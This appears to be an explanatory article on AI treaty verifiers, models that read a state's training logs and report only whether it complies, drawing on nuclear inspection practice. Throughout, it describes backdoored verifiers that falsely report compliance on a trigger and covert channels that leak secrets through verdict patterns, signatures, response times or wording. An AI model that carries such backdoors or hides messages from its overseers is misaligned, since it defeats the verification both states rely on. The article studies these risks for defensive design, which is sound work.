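# Inspecting an AI treaty verifier before use: what host and inspector learn from each level of access

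## What an AI treaty verifier does and what each side fears

An AI treaty verifier is an AI model that examines one state's confidential material and reports to another state only whether the first is keeping an agreement. The idea comes from research on international limits on AI, where the evidence of compliance is in records that no government would willingly show a rival. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors had a similar problem with warheads.

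An AI treaty might bar two states from training any model with more than a set amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that restricts the scale of training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a milder one, in which the two countries must declare any training run above a threshold in advance and submit it to monitoring. Under either agreement, someone has to check what the data centres did. The state being checked is the host, and the state that relies on the result is the inspector. The host holds training logs, which record which chips ran, for how long, and on what code and data. The verifier reads these logs and produces a verdict, "compliant" or "not compliant", which is all the inspector should receive.

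A verifier has to do more than add up the computation in a host's logs, because a host that wants to cheat can spread one large training run over many small clusters, or log it as ordinary use of a finished model. Logs can also mislead when the host is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the case of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 operations while the chips, which repeat some steps to save memory, perform 1.5 × 10^25. Sorting out such cases takes a reader who understands code and context. A human expert could do it, but would remember the host's methods afterward. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this is the main reason to prefer software, which programmers can design to store and transmit only what the job requires.

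Worry about what inspectors might learn has hindered agreements before. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also use their visits to spy. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, but the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checks.

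### Two duties from warhead inspection

An instrument that confirms what is inside a nuclear weapon also collects data about the weapon's design. Engineers addressed this with the information barrier, which *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the monitoring party while supporting an accurate assessment of what the host has declared. The measurement stays secret, and the display shows only an agreed, unclassified result.

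*Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sets two criteria for such a device: no classified information may reach the monitoring party, and the monitoring party must be convinced that the display accurately represents what was measured. The host checks the first through certification, and the inspector checks the second through authentication. Both terms apply fairly well to a verifier that reads training logs. Before the host gives the verifier access to its logs, it certifies that the model will not reveal them. Before the inspector relies on a verdict, it authenticates the model that produced it. The two states would also need joint procedures for doing this, and could adapt some from nuclear inspections.

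### Why the fears are opposite

The host fears leakage, meaning that the inspector learns any of its secrets beyond what the verdict conveys. The inspector fears rubber-stamping, meaning that the verifier reports "compliant" when the logs contain a violation.

A verifier that always prints "compliant" would protect the host, because its output would reveal nothing about the logs, but it would be worthless to the inspector. A verifier that printed the logs in full would satisfy the inspector but expose everything in them that the host wants to keep secret. The host also fears a false alarm. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an isolated multinational committee could investigate whatever an automated check flags, but they admit that it may be hard to do this without exposing sensitive information. A wrong "not compliant" could therefore lead to foreign officials reading the logs.

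Both faults can be accidental or deliberate. Nuclear engineers call the deliberate kind a "hidden switch", which Tolk describes as a feature that lets an adversary make equipment perform correctly during testing and give altered results in actual use. He notes that performance testing will not detect it. His remedy starts with designing a simple, modular system, documenting everything, and opening all source code to inspection.

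An AI model fails most of that list. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Even a small language model has billions of them. No engineer chose them one by one, and no one can read them as a programmer reads source code. Whoever controls the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the model meets a trigger, an input or condition known only to whoever planted it. For example, an odd file name in the training logs might make the verifier return "compliant" for every run that follows. A backdoor could also serve the inspector. If the verifier gives a separate verdict on each batch of logs, a planted rule could use the pattern of verdicts to send a message about the host's methods, which is why limits on the output matter so much to the host.

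A host that knows a backdoor's trigger can put it into every log that would reveal cheating, so that the classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) misses them all. Scher and Thiergart argue that a classifier could miss many forbidden uses of an AI system and still do its job, since serious cheating takes many attempts and the inspector needs to catch only one. Their argument works when the misses are accidental and roughly random, but not when the host can cause them with a backdoor.

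### How the burden moves with the builder

If the host built the verifier, authentication is the hard part. The host has little reason to plant a leak of its own secrets, though it may have left one by accident, but it has a strong reason to plant a trigger that makes the verifier report "compliant".

If the inspector built the verifier, the hard part is certification. Scher and Thiergart describe such an arrangement for monitoring how a country uses its AI models. Country X, the inspector, develops a classifier that country Y, the host, has to run. Y confirms that only a small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", can travel back to X. They also want X to hide the classifier's workings from Y, because Y could evade the classifier more easily if it knew them. This secrecy helps protect the inspector from being cheated, but it also keeps the host from examining the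 weights, so the host has to rely on the limit on what can travel back to X.

Building the verifier jointly would let both sides see the code and data that went into it, but seems unlikely to settle their fears. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about their proposed "Evaluations Bot", a system that two countries would design together to test each other's AI models. They expect the shared design process to give both sides faith that the bot is competent and has no backdoor that leaks secrets. But engineers from both sides would have worked on the model, so each side would have grounds to suspect the other's engineers and would still have as much to check. Their view of the code and data may also be incomplete, because the teams would probably start from an existing model and inherit anything its developer, or its developer's government, had put there.

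### Four levels of access

How well a party can carry out its duty depends on what the other side lets it do with the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the types of access used in audits of AI systems in general, and its scheme needs only one change to fit a treaty verifier.

Black-box querying lets a party send the verifier inputs and see its outputs. The inspector can write artificial training logs, hide violations in some of them, and count how many the verifier catches.

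Fine-tuning access lets a party train a copy of the model further and observe how it changes. Casper and colleagues treat this as part of white-box access, but it should be a separate category because the model's owner can retrain the model on request and return only the new model's answers, without sharing any weights. Auditors want fine-tuning access because retraining can bring out dormant capabilities.

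White-box inspection gives an auditor access to the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. The auditor can then calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, and use the result to search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing. Casper and colleagues also describe a variant in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

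Source-and-data review covers the code, training data, settings and random numbers used to train the model. Most of this is what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which lets auditors trace a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision.

They argue mainly that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

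*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access. It treats this level as the minimum for an informative audit, notes that it carries lower risks than deeper access, and maintains that a system's answers to queries faithfully reflect how it would behave in practice. That last claim may be close enough to true for a company's product. But the inspector of a treaty verifier fears that the model will behave one way under test and another way on the host's real logs, and the claim assumes this won't happen. Casper and colleagues mainly had commercial developers in mind, and a state that planted a backdoor is a harder opponent than a firm that wants a good report.

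### The model as a trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2025), gives the fullest statement of the idea behind a verifier. It begins with an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. Cryptographic protocols can solve it by computing on hidden inputs, but they need an exactly specified calculation. The paper proposes that the two instead agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a short list of permitted outputs, and then let the model answer. This is useful when the question is too loose to write as a formula. In one example, which comes close to the case of the training logs, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its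 business secrets. A model that both have approved reads the company's code and database and may output only "YES" or "NO".

They set three conditions. First, the model must have no memory, so that nothing from one examination can appear in a later one. Second, information must enter and leave by fixed, agreed paths, and the parties must be able to confirm that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task.

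The scheme depends most on the last condition, that someone has already vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. Shumailov and colleagues assume this vetting and do not set out how to do it, though between hostile states it is most of the problem. They acknowledge that the guarantees they need are not yet available, and that a model can offer only heuristic assurance where cryptography offers proof. Using an openly published model would make it easier to confirm which model is running, but they point out that it would also let adversaries work offline on inputs that fool it. In their small trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, checked solutions to a map-colouring problem, and 83% of the solutions it approved were correct. Models have improved so much since then that the trial has little bearing on their competence today, but the gap in the vetting remains.

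Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, turned the idea into working software. They ran language models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a computer's processors that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of what ran there. They chose this over pure cryptography because it is faster. By the figures they cite, the sealed hardware slows a model by less than 7%, while one cryptographic method takes about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a word fragment. They also retrained the models to resist hostile queries and added a second model that checks each answer and has it rewritten if it reveals anything sensitive. Together, these two protections cut the share of answers to hostile queries that revealed sensitive items from between 49% and 100%, depending on the model and the task, to 4% or less.

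Those numbers may not carry over to a treaty. The models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, and the texts came from public datasets. An automatic detector counted only names, places, dates and contact details as sensitive, so it would have missed a leaked training method. Duddu and He call their leakage rates a lower bound. The models also answered in free text, whereas a two-word verdict cannot include passages from a log and could leak information only through its pattern or timing.

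A larger difficulty is that all parties must trust the hardware's maker, such as Intel or Nvidia, and the Chinese government might well refuse. Duddu and He also exclude attacks that read secrets from the hardware's physical side effects. Their experiments cover adversaries who send hostile queries to a model no one has tampered with, but not a party that tampered with the model beforehand. The environment signs a fingerprint of the weights, which takes about a minute to compute and proves to both sides which model ran, but a model with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint.

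No state is known to have used a verifier of this kind. So far there are only this prototype and a number of proposals. One, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, is that AIs could inspect a rival's code and output a single bit to signal compliance. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI systems that work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away, and added that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Political obstacles may hold the idea back longer than engineering ones. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) observes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have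 been political, at home as well as abroad, and expects AI verification to meet the same ones.

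## Agreeing who inspects which copy, where and in what order

Host and inspector both need to examine the verifier, and each will worry that the other may have tampered with it. Before testing begins, the two states have to agree who handles which copy, in whose building and in what order. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their solution also applies to AI models.

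### The final access problem

Suppose the host certifies an instrument and hands it to the inspector, who authenticates it in private. The inspector could have added a hidden transmitter, so the host wants to check it again. After that check, the inspector has reason to doubt it again. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, attribute this problem to both parties wanting final access to the equipment.

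The inspector can't put off the inspection until after the measurement, because an instrument that has measured a warhead may still hold secret data and the host will not let the inspector open it. The same goes for a computer that has read the host's training logs.

Often one side concedes. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectors build and authenticate the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. For some warhead-measuring systems, the host has instead built the equipment and the inspectors have been allowed only a limited examination. But inspectors who concede too much gain nothing. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) point out in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that if inspectors cannot establish that the equipment is credible, it would be cheaper just to believe the host's declaration about the plutonium in its storage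 canisters.

### The Los Alamos procedure, applied to a model

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos National Laboratory propose that the two sides design the equipment together. The host then certifies several identical units. The inspector picks one at random for use and at least one more to take home and examine. The spares stay under joint seal. Both sides test the unit picked for use together, then use it for the real measurement.

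Joint development comes first because it lets each side build in what it will later need to check. MacArthur and colleagues found that nearly the same design principles matter for certification and authentication: simple modules, full documentation and parts that anyone can inspect. Neither side may include a "black box", an element that the other does not fully understand. Two states could apply this rule to a verifier's code, prompt and training data, but not to its weights, which even the people who trained the model do not fully understand.

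Joint development gives both parties an identical reference copy of the design. If the verifier is a model, the host can use its copy to try millions of wordings of a log until one passes. This is hardly a problem with a radiation detector, because a host with a copy must still produce an object that gives off the right radiation.

The next steps, certifying several units and choosing among them at random, protect against tampering with individual units. Suppose the host presents ten units, and the inspector takes one for use and one for inspection. If the host has altered *k* of them, it succeeds when the unit in use is altered and the inspected unit is not, which happens with probability (*k*/10) × ((10 − *k*)/9). The host's best choice is to alter five, which succeeds 28% of the time. If the inspector takes three units home to inspect, the host's best chance falls to about 13%.

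This arithmetic holds only if the inspector can recognise a bad unit, and an inspector may well miss a backdoor in the weights. Every copy has the same backdoor, so it doesn't matter which one the inspector picks, and the copy taken home looks just like the copy in use. Random selection guards against a swapped copy but not against a flaw that all copies share. Even for nuclear equipment, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* against treating it as a panacea. Random selection lets the inspector examine a unit somewhere with time and privacy, but someone still has to do the examination, and both units must stay unchanged after the choice.

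The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which took effect in 1990, offers a precedent with the roles reversed. It let American and Soviet inspectors bring their own equipment to measure the other side's explosions, and the host feared that this equipment would collect more than it should. The inspectors therefore delivered two identical sets of most of the main measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for use and put its own seals on it. The host could then examine the other set for up to 30 days with no inspectors present, and had to return it in the same condition. For the sensors and their cables, the two sides first mixed the sets and redistributed the items at random.

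The inspector learns most by examining a copy at home. MacArthur and colleagues say that hardware and software can be completely reverse-engineered with enough time and access. That may be true of a radiation detector, but nobody can yet completely reverse-engineer a large model. Home examination still lets the inspector use as much time and computing power as it has available, and it hides from the host which flaws the inspector is looking for.

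Joint testing on site is much easier for a model than for a warhead detector. The detector needs test objects containing kilograms of plutonium or uranium, and MacArthur and colleagues could not think of a way to put one in place without the host knowing which one it was. Artificial training logs cost almost nothing to make. An inspector with a copy of the model at home can run a thousand logs through it, then check that the machine on site gives the same results. This would expose a careless substitution, but not a host that runs the agreed model during tests and another one afterward, or a backdoor whose trigger is in none of the test logs.

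Seals matter as soon as anyone has certified or chosen an item. The test-ban treaty let each side touch certain timing devices only while the other watched. The two states could encrypt stored weights so that decrypting them requires a key from each side. The computer is harder to protect because it stays in the host's building after the inspectors leave.

### Host's hardware, inspector's program

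Another approach divides the equipment between the parties. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack et al., 2024) describes a device from Sandia National Laboratories with a "red side", which processes the secret measurement, and a "black side", which receives only a non-sensitive result and displays it. The host provides the red side's hardware, and the inspector provides its firmware, the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side. No hardware built by the inspector touches the secret data, and the inspector knows which program is meant to do the calculation.

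In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) proposed letting one party supply a module that the other can still trust. They add that programmable devices make both parties' duties harder. Computers that run AI models are highly programmable, so this difficulty applies to them too.

The host would supply the verifier's computer, and the inspector would supply the weights, prompt and software. The host could then stop worrying about hidden transmitters and concentrate on what the program can put into its output. The inspector would still have to worry that the computer might change every "not compliant" to "compliant". The computer also has to hold the weights in a usable form, so the host could copy them and practise fooling the verifier unless something stops it from reading them.

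*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, suggests a way to deal with a compromised computer. A sealed room at the host's data centre would hold at least three machines, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Glass fibre splitters, which are simple enough for both sides to inspect, would send each machine the same input and show each side the same output. A result would leave the room only if the machines' outputs matched.

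Comparing verdicts from three machines protects against a doctored machine as long as the machines don't share a weakness. Two-word verdicts may be easier to match than long text, where small rounding differences between chips can change the wording. But all three machines would run the same weights, so the comparison would miss a backdoor in the weights that produced the same false "compliant" on each machine.

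### What a fingerprint proves

Both approaches depend on knowing that the weights in use are the ones the parties inspected. This can be checked with little computation using a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the string, and with a good hash function there is no practical way to construct two different files with the same string. If the inspector's copy at home and the copy in the data centre have the same fingerprint, they are the same model.

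For the weights, fingerprints work better than random selection because the parties can check every copy instead of sampling one in ten. Random selection remains useful for the computers, which have no such fingerprint.

Some machine has to compute the hash, and a rigged machine could display the expected string while running something else. Secure hardware addresses this with remote attestation. The party that wants proof sends a fresh random number. The chip measures the software it has loaded, combines this measurement with the random number, and signs both with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on how well the maker built the secure region, whether the list of approved software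 is up to date, and how far one trusts the hardware vendor.

The fingerprint must cover the prompt as well as the weights, because a different prompt can make a strict verifier lenient. In Duddu and He's prototype, one signed statement links the weights, prompt, input and output. Their system computes the fingerprint of the weights once, at startup, and reuses it for every later answer, so it relies on the sealed memory to keep the weights unchanged. Geelhood and colleagues propose that the parties verify the state of the equipment before each use. For a verifier, this could mean restarting it and computing a new fingerprint before every inspection.

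The evidence needs a fingerprint too, or the host could show the verifier one set of logs and keep another. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that answers questions about private files from inside secure hardware. The files' owner first commits to a hash of each file, and the auditor aborts if it receives one that doesn't match. The owner and the auditor also sign a running hash of everything they exchange. These steps establish which files the auditor saw, but not whether the files are genuine. The prototype would be unusable in a treaty because it can call an outside model such as GPT or Gemini for its reasoning, and the signed measurement then covers the auditor's program but not the weights that produce the answer.

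### Attested audits and what they assume

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses the same hardware to certify an inspection when the model's owner will not show the weights and the auditor will not show the tests. Each party confirms that the secure region is running the agreed, published software, then sends in its material encrypted. The tests run inside the region, in a compartment that prevents a malicious model or malicious test code from interfering with the measurements. The region then outputs one overall result, with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

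This suits a treaty verifier well, because the inspector could try its hidden violations on the model without revealing them to the host or taking the weights away. The test code runs next to the weights, so in principle it could also retrain a copy of the model or read its internal activity, although the prototype only ran standard benchmarks.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced about two tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. This matters less now that graphics chips have their own secure modes. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for several chips at once as a limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between chips, which allows much larger models.

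To save memory, the prototype tested a compressed version of the model, on the assumption that the results would approximate those for the full model. This may be good enough for a company's product, but two hostile states should insist on testing the exact weights they will use, because some behaviour could exist in only one of the versions.

The most important assumption is that the manufacturer can be trusted. Scher and Thiergart consider the methods for matching the tested model to the deployed one nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. The working draft on low-trust verification notes that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Remote attestation also conflicts with the Los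 Alamos rules because it depends on a secret key that neither state can examine. In slides for their 2012 talk, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron rule out secret keys as a kind of black box.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the signature it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because breaking any one system exposes them. The inspector might welcome that tradeoff for an audit on artificial logs, but the host should refuse it once real logs are involved.

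Even with perfect hardware, an attested audit proves only that certain tests gave a certain result on a certain model, and those tests may have missed a backdoor.

### Conditions of access

The two states still have to negotiate the terms of each examination. The table gives one workable set of terms for a verifier that one state built and the other must certify.

| Level of access | Place | Copies | Tools |
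|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box querying | On site, on the machine that will be used | The tester takes none | Each side's own test logs, hidden from the other |
| Fine-tuning access | On site, on a separate machine that both sides watch | Both sides watch the wiping of every retrained copy | Own training examples, agreed training software |
| White-box inspection | At home for the inspector, on site for the host | The inspector may keep one; the host takes none | Own tools at home, approved tools on site |
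| Source-and-data review | Code at home; data on site if it contains secrets | Code may stay with the reviewer, secret data may not | Own tools for code, approved tools for secret data |

Inspectors who work at home have privacy and unlimited time. Working on site lets the owner watch over the weights and data, but it is slow. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency, reports that joint exercises with Britain between 2000 and 2015 were hampered by limits on the number of inspectors and escorts, the facility's operating hours and the availability of equipment. During the first exercise, at the British weapons plant at Burghfield in 2002, minor issues initially grew into disagreement and mistrust. The two countries were close allies with a legal right to share nuclear secrets, so rivals should expect more difficulty and should put the conditions in writing before anyone travels.

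The table treats the two sides unequally because keeping a copy at home would help a cheating host more than a prying inspector. The low-trust draft warns that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas until an attack is reliable, and a host could do this with the verifier's weights. An inspector's copy is less dangerous to the host, unless the host trained the model on real logs, in which case the weights may contain secrets. A host that built the verifier, or helped to build it, already has the weights, so no rule about access will prevent it from rehearsing.

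An inspector that keeps its copy can search it again when someone invents a better method of finding backdoors. Destroying the copy protects the builder's technology, but nobody can prove that a file taken home no longer exists. Destruction can be checked better on site. The draft describes filling a machine's entire memory with random data and then asking for random samples of it, which would show that no room remains for anything else. It estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI chips and hours for their disks. Engineers are still testing the method.

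Inspectors can use their own tools or tools both sides have agreed on. A party trusts its own tools most, and the other side cannot prepare for tests it has never seen. The Los Alamos slides recommend that the parties agree where to connect to the equipment but that each decide alone what to do there. Agreed tools let both sides repeat a finding if they later dispute it, and they reassure the host's security officers. The US–UK exercises kept out unauthorised equipment, and the test-ban treaty gave the host 45 days to approve or reject what inspectors wanted to bring. An inspector's software could go through a similar approval, or it could run unseen inside a sealed machine that releases only an agreed summary.

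Giving both states equal hours to inspect the verifier is easy to negotiate and looks fair, especially if each state is host in one inspection and inspector in the next. MacArthur and colleagues rely on this reciprocity, and on each side's right to veto the equipment, to discourage a host from abusing its position. But they assume that both states are committed to the agreement. Equal hours also don't ensure equal scrutiny, because the side that built the verifier already knows it, and a team with ten thousand chips can search far more in an hour than a team with ten. It would make more sense to give extra time to the side that did not build the verifier and to agree on computing power as well as hours.

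Who inspects the verifier will probably depend on the number of states involved. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an international institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplied them in 47.4% of cases. If the United States and China agreed on a verifier, American and Chinese engineers would therefore most likely each inspect it for their own government.

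A larger treaty could assign inspection to a permanent body, so that dozens of states would not each demand a copy of the weights. That body might struggle to find staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Searching weights for a backdoor takes rarer skills than reading code or counting missed violations, so the shortage would affect white-box inspection most.

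**Changes to the model.** Any change gives the model a new fingerprint, and under the simplest rule, earlier inspection results then lapse. Likewise, under the test-ban treaty, if the inspectors modified or replaced equipment that the host had rejected, the new version went through the same examination. Even a harmless correction restarts the process, but a more lenient rule could let a party submit a clean model and add a backdoor in an update. Freezing the model for years would avoid repeated inspections, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a frozen verifier would soon be reading logs of training methods developed after it was trained. The states could instead agree to replace the model on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, and keep the old version in service until both have finished inspecting the new one. If someone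 discovers a vulnerability in the secure hardware in the meantime, the parties would have to repeat every check that relied on that hardware's signature, even though the weights' fingerprint stays the same.

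## Limiting what the verdict can leak

The host can do part of its certification by restricting what leaves the machine, without examining the model. Suppose the host writes a short program that passes on "compliant" or "not compliant" and blocks everything else. The verifier may have read every secret in the training logs, and its weights may contain a backdoor, but the inspector still receives only one of two verdicts. The inspector has to check that the program doesn't swap the verdicts, which is much easier than searching billions of weights.

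### How much a verdict can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict with *k* possible values can divide the host's possible secrets into at most *k* groups, so it reveals at most log₂(*k*) bits about them. After *n* inspections, the inspector has seen one of *k*ⁿ possible sequences of verdicts, which can carry at most *n* × log₂(*k*) bits. This limit doesn't depend on how the verifier works, so it holds even if the inspector built the verifier to spy.

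| What the inspector receives | Most bits per inspection | Most bits over 200 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One of two verdicts | 1 | 200 |
| One of three verdicts, such as "compliant", "not compliant" and "unclear" | 1.58 | about 317 |
| One of two verdicts, after one of eight distinguishable response times | 4 | 800 |
| One of two verdicts, with a 300-word report | 301 | about 60,000 |

The eight response times add three bits to each verdict, because log₂(8) is 3. The figure for the report assumes that the model can choose between two wordings for each word, such as "big" or "large", which gives one bit per word. A model that could pick every word freely from a list of 1,000 could send about ten bits per word, or ten times as much.

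Whether 200 bits is a lot depends on the secret. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, too many to leak through any realistic number of verdicts. But a 128-bit encryption key would fit into 128 yes-or-no verdicts, so the host should keep keys and other short secrets out of the logs. The 60,000 bits in the reports amount to about 7,500 characters of plain text, or two to three pages, which may be enough to describe a new training method.

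Even an honest verdict can reveal a protected fact. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues simulated the inspection of a container that should hold caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wanted to prove that the contents were legitimate without revealing which second isotope it contained. The information barrier displayed only "Valid" or "Invalid", depending on whether the radiation count fell within an accepted range. A badly chosen range could reveal nearly 0.8 of the one bit that the host wanted to protect. A narrower range revealed very little of that bit and still gave the inspector a fair amount of information about legitimacy.

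How much the verdict leaks depends on what the inspector already knows. If an inspector has worked out that a training run used either 0.9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a verdict on whether it exceeded a threshold of 10^25 would reveal which figure is correct. The host can't find out what the inspector knows, so Reinhardt and colleagues propose that both sides calculate the leakage for the worst case.

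### The cost of leaking through a verdict

Suppose the host always complies, so an honest verifier would report "compliant" 200 times. A backdoor can send a message through the verdicts only by changing some of them to "not compliant", which the host knows to be false. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, contrasted programs that give wrong results with programs that leak their users' data. Wrong results leave the user with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. A leak through a yes-or-no verdict requires wrong results, so it does leave the host with evidence.

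The practical limit is much lower than 200 bits. If the host would stop the inspections at the fourth false alarm, a backdoor could use at most three without ending them. There are about 1.3 million ways to place up to three false alarms among 200 verdicts, enough to encode about 20 bits.

A backdoor could disguise its signals as honest mistakes. A verifier that wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time would raise about four false alarms in 200 inspections, and a backdoor that controlled their timing could send about 26 bits without looking unusual. For nuclear measurements, *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) calls it essential that all parties agree on a single set of acceptable error rates. For a verifier, the agreed false-alarm rate would also determine how much a backdoor could send unnoticed.

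The host can count false alarms only if it sees the verdicts. Scher and Thiergart would hide a classifier's verdicts from the host, as well as its workings. Hiding the verdicts would deprive the host of its best evidence of a leak. It would also require encrypting each verdict on its way out, and the host could not easily tell whether an encrypted message contained one bit or a hundred. As a compromise, the host could see the verdicts after a delay, but it should insist on seeing them eventually.

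### Wording, signatures and response times

A leak through the wording of a report has no such drawback, because the verdict stays true. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", in case the choice of word was a signal. The recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that it was.

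A host could also limit leaks by having a second AI model reword each report. The rewriting model in Duddu and He's prototype would not be enough, because it changes only the answers that a monitor has flagged. The monitor would miss a message hidden in harmless-looking phrases, so a treaty host would need to reword every report. The verifier's choice and order of facts could still carry information. The inspector would also have to authenticate the rewriting model, since it could change a report's meaning.

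Filters on free text also can't guarantee a limit on what leaks, as a short list of verdicts can. In one of Duddu and He's tasks, training one model against hostile questions made it more likely to reveal secrets when questioned indirectly, for example when asked for a description. The share of its answers that gave something away rose from 61% to 89%, and the monitor and rewriting model then cut it to 5%. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026), which covers covert signals between AI agents, warns that low measured leakage can be misleading unless the system also checks every message against fixed rules.

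A two-word verdict leaves no room to hide a message in its wording, but the inspector will want a digital signature on it to prove that it came from the verifier and not from a host official. That signature can also hide a message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes how this problem came to light in a 1978 arms control plan. The United States wanted to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes sealed units that would report "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum from a Soviet-built module. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the checksum could also reveal the unit's location, since ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

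The flaw was real, though a reader cited by ScienceBlogs suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with another missile. The United States never used the plan, apparently because of its cost. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the flaw with a simple case in which the same message has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts either one, finds the message it expected, and lets it pass. The receiver gains one extra bit by noting which form arrived.

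By 1998, according to Simmons, popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At that rate, 200 signed verdicts could carry about 40,000 hidden bits instead of 200. The signer can hide these bits because it freely chooses a random number. The two states could remove that choice by using a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, or by generating the random number together through a procedure that neither controls.

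Response times can leak information in the same way, for example if the verifier takes slightly longer when a log contains a certain method. Adding random delays would only slow the leak. Lampson points out that a sender can get a message through a noisy channel if it has any effect at all on the system. The host should instead release every verdict after the same fixed time, such as exactly 24 hours after the verifier receives the logs.

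Duddu and He fix the length of the model's output so that the time taken to generate it doesn't depend on the answer. But the delay has to cover every step, including any rewriting. In their system, a clean answer takes about 11 seconds and a rewritten one about 40, so unless something evens out the difference, anyone timing the answers could tell which ones had contained something sensitive.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address the problem for a whole data centre. Devices on its cables would record a fingerprint of all traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind it. Fingerprints don't capture messages hidden in timing, analogue signals or network packet headers, so a separate gateway would remove them. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small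 team of engineers for a few months. A verifier that sends one word per inspection should need something simpler.

The host also has to count error messages, refusals and crashes as possible outputs, so a yes-or-no verdict has three values if the verifier can fail to answer. A refusal can be especially revealing. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives examples of models that repeated a list but left out the one item that overlapped with their confidential instructions, which revealed it. The host's program could turn everything except a clear "compliant" into "not compliant", though that would add false alarms. The bill for computing time can also leak information, as Lampson noted, so the host should pay it.

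### Memory and the choice of questions

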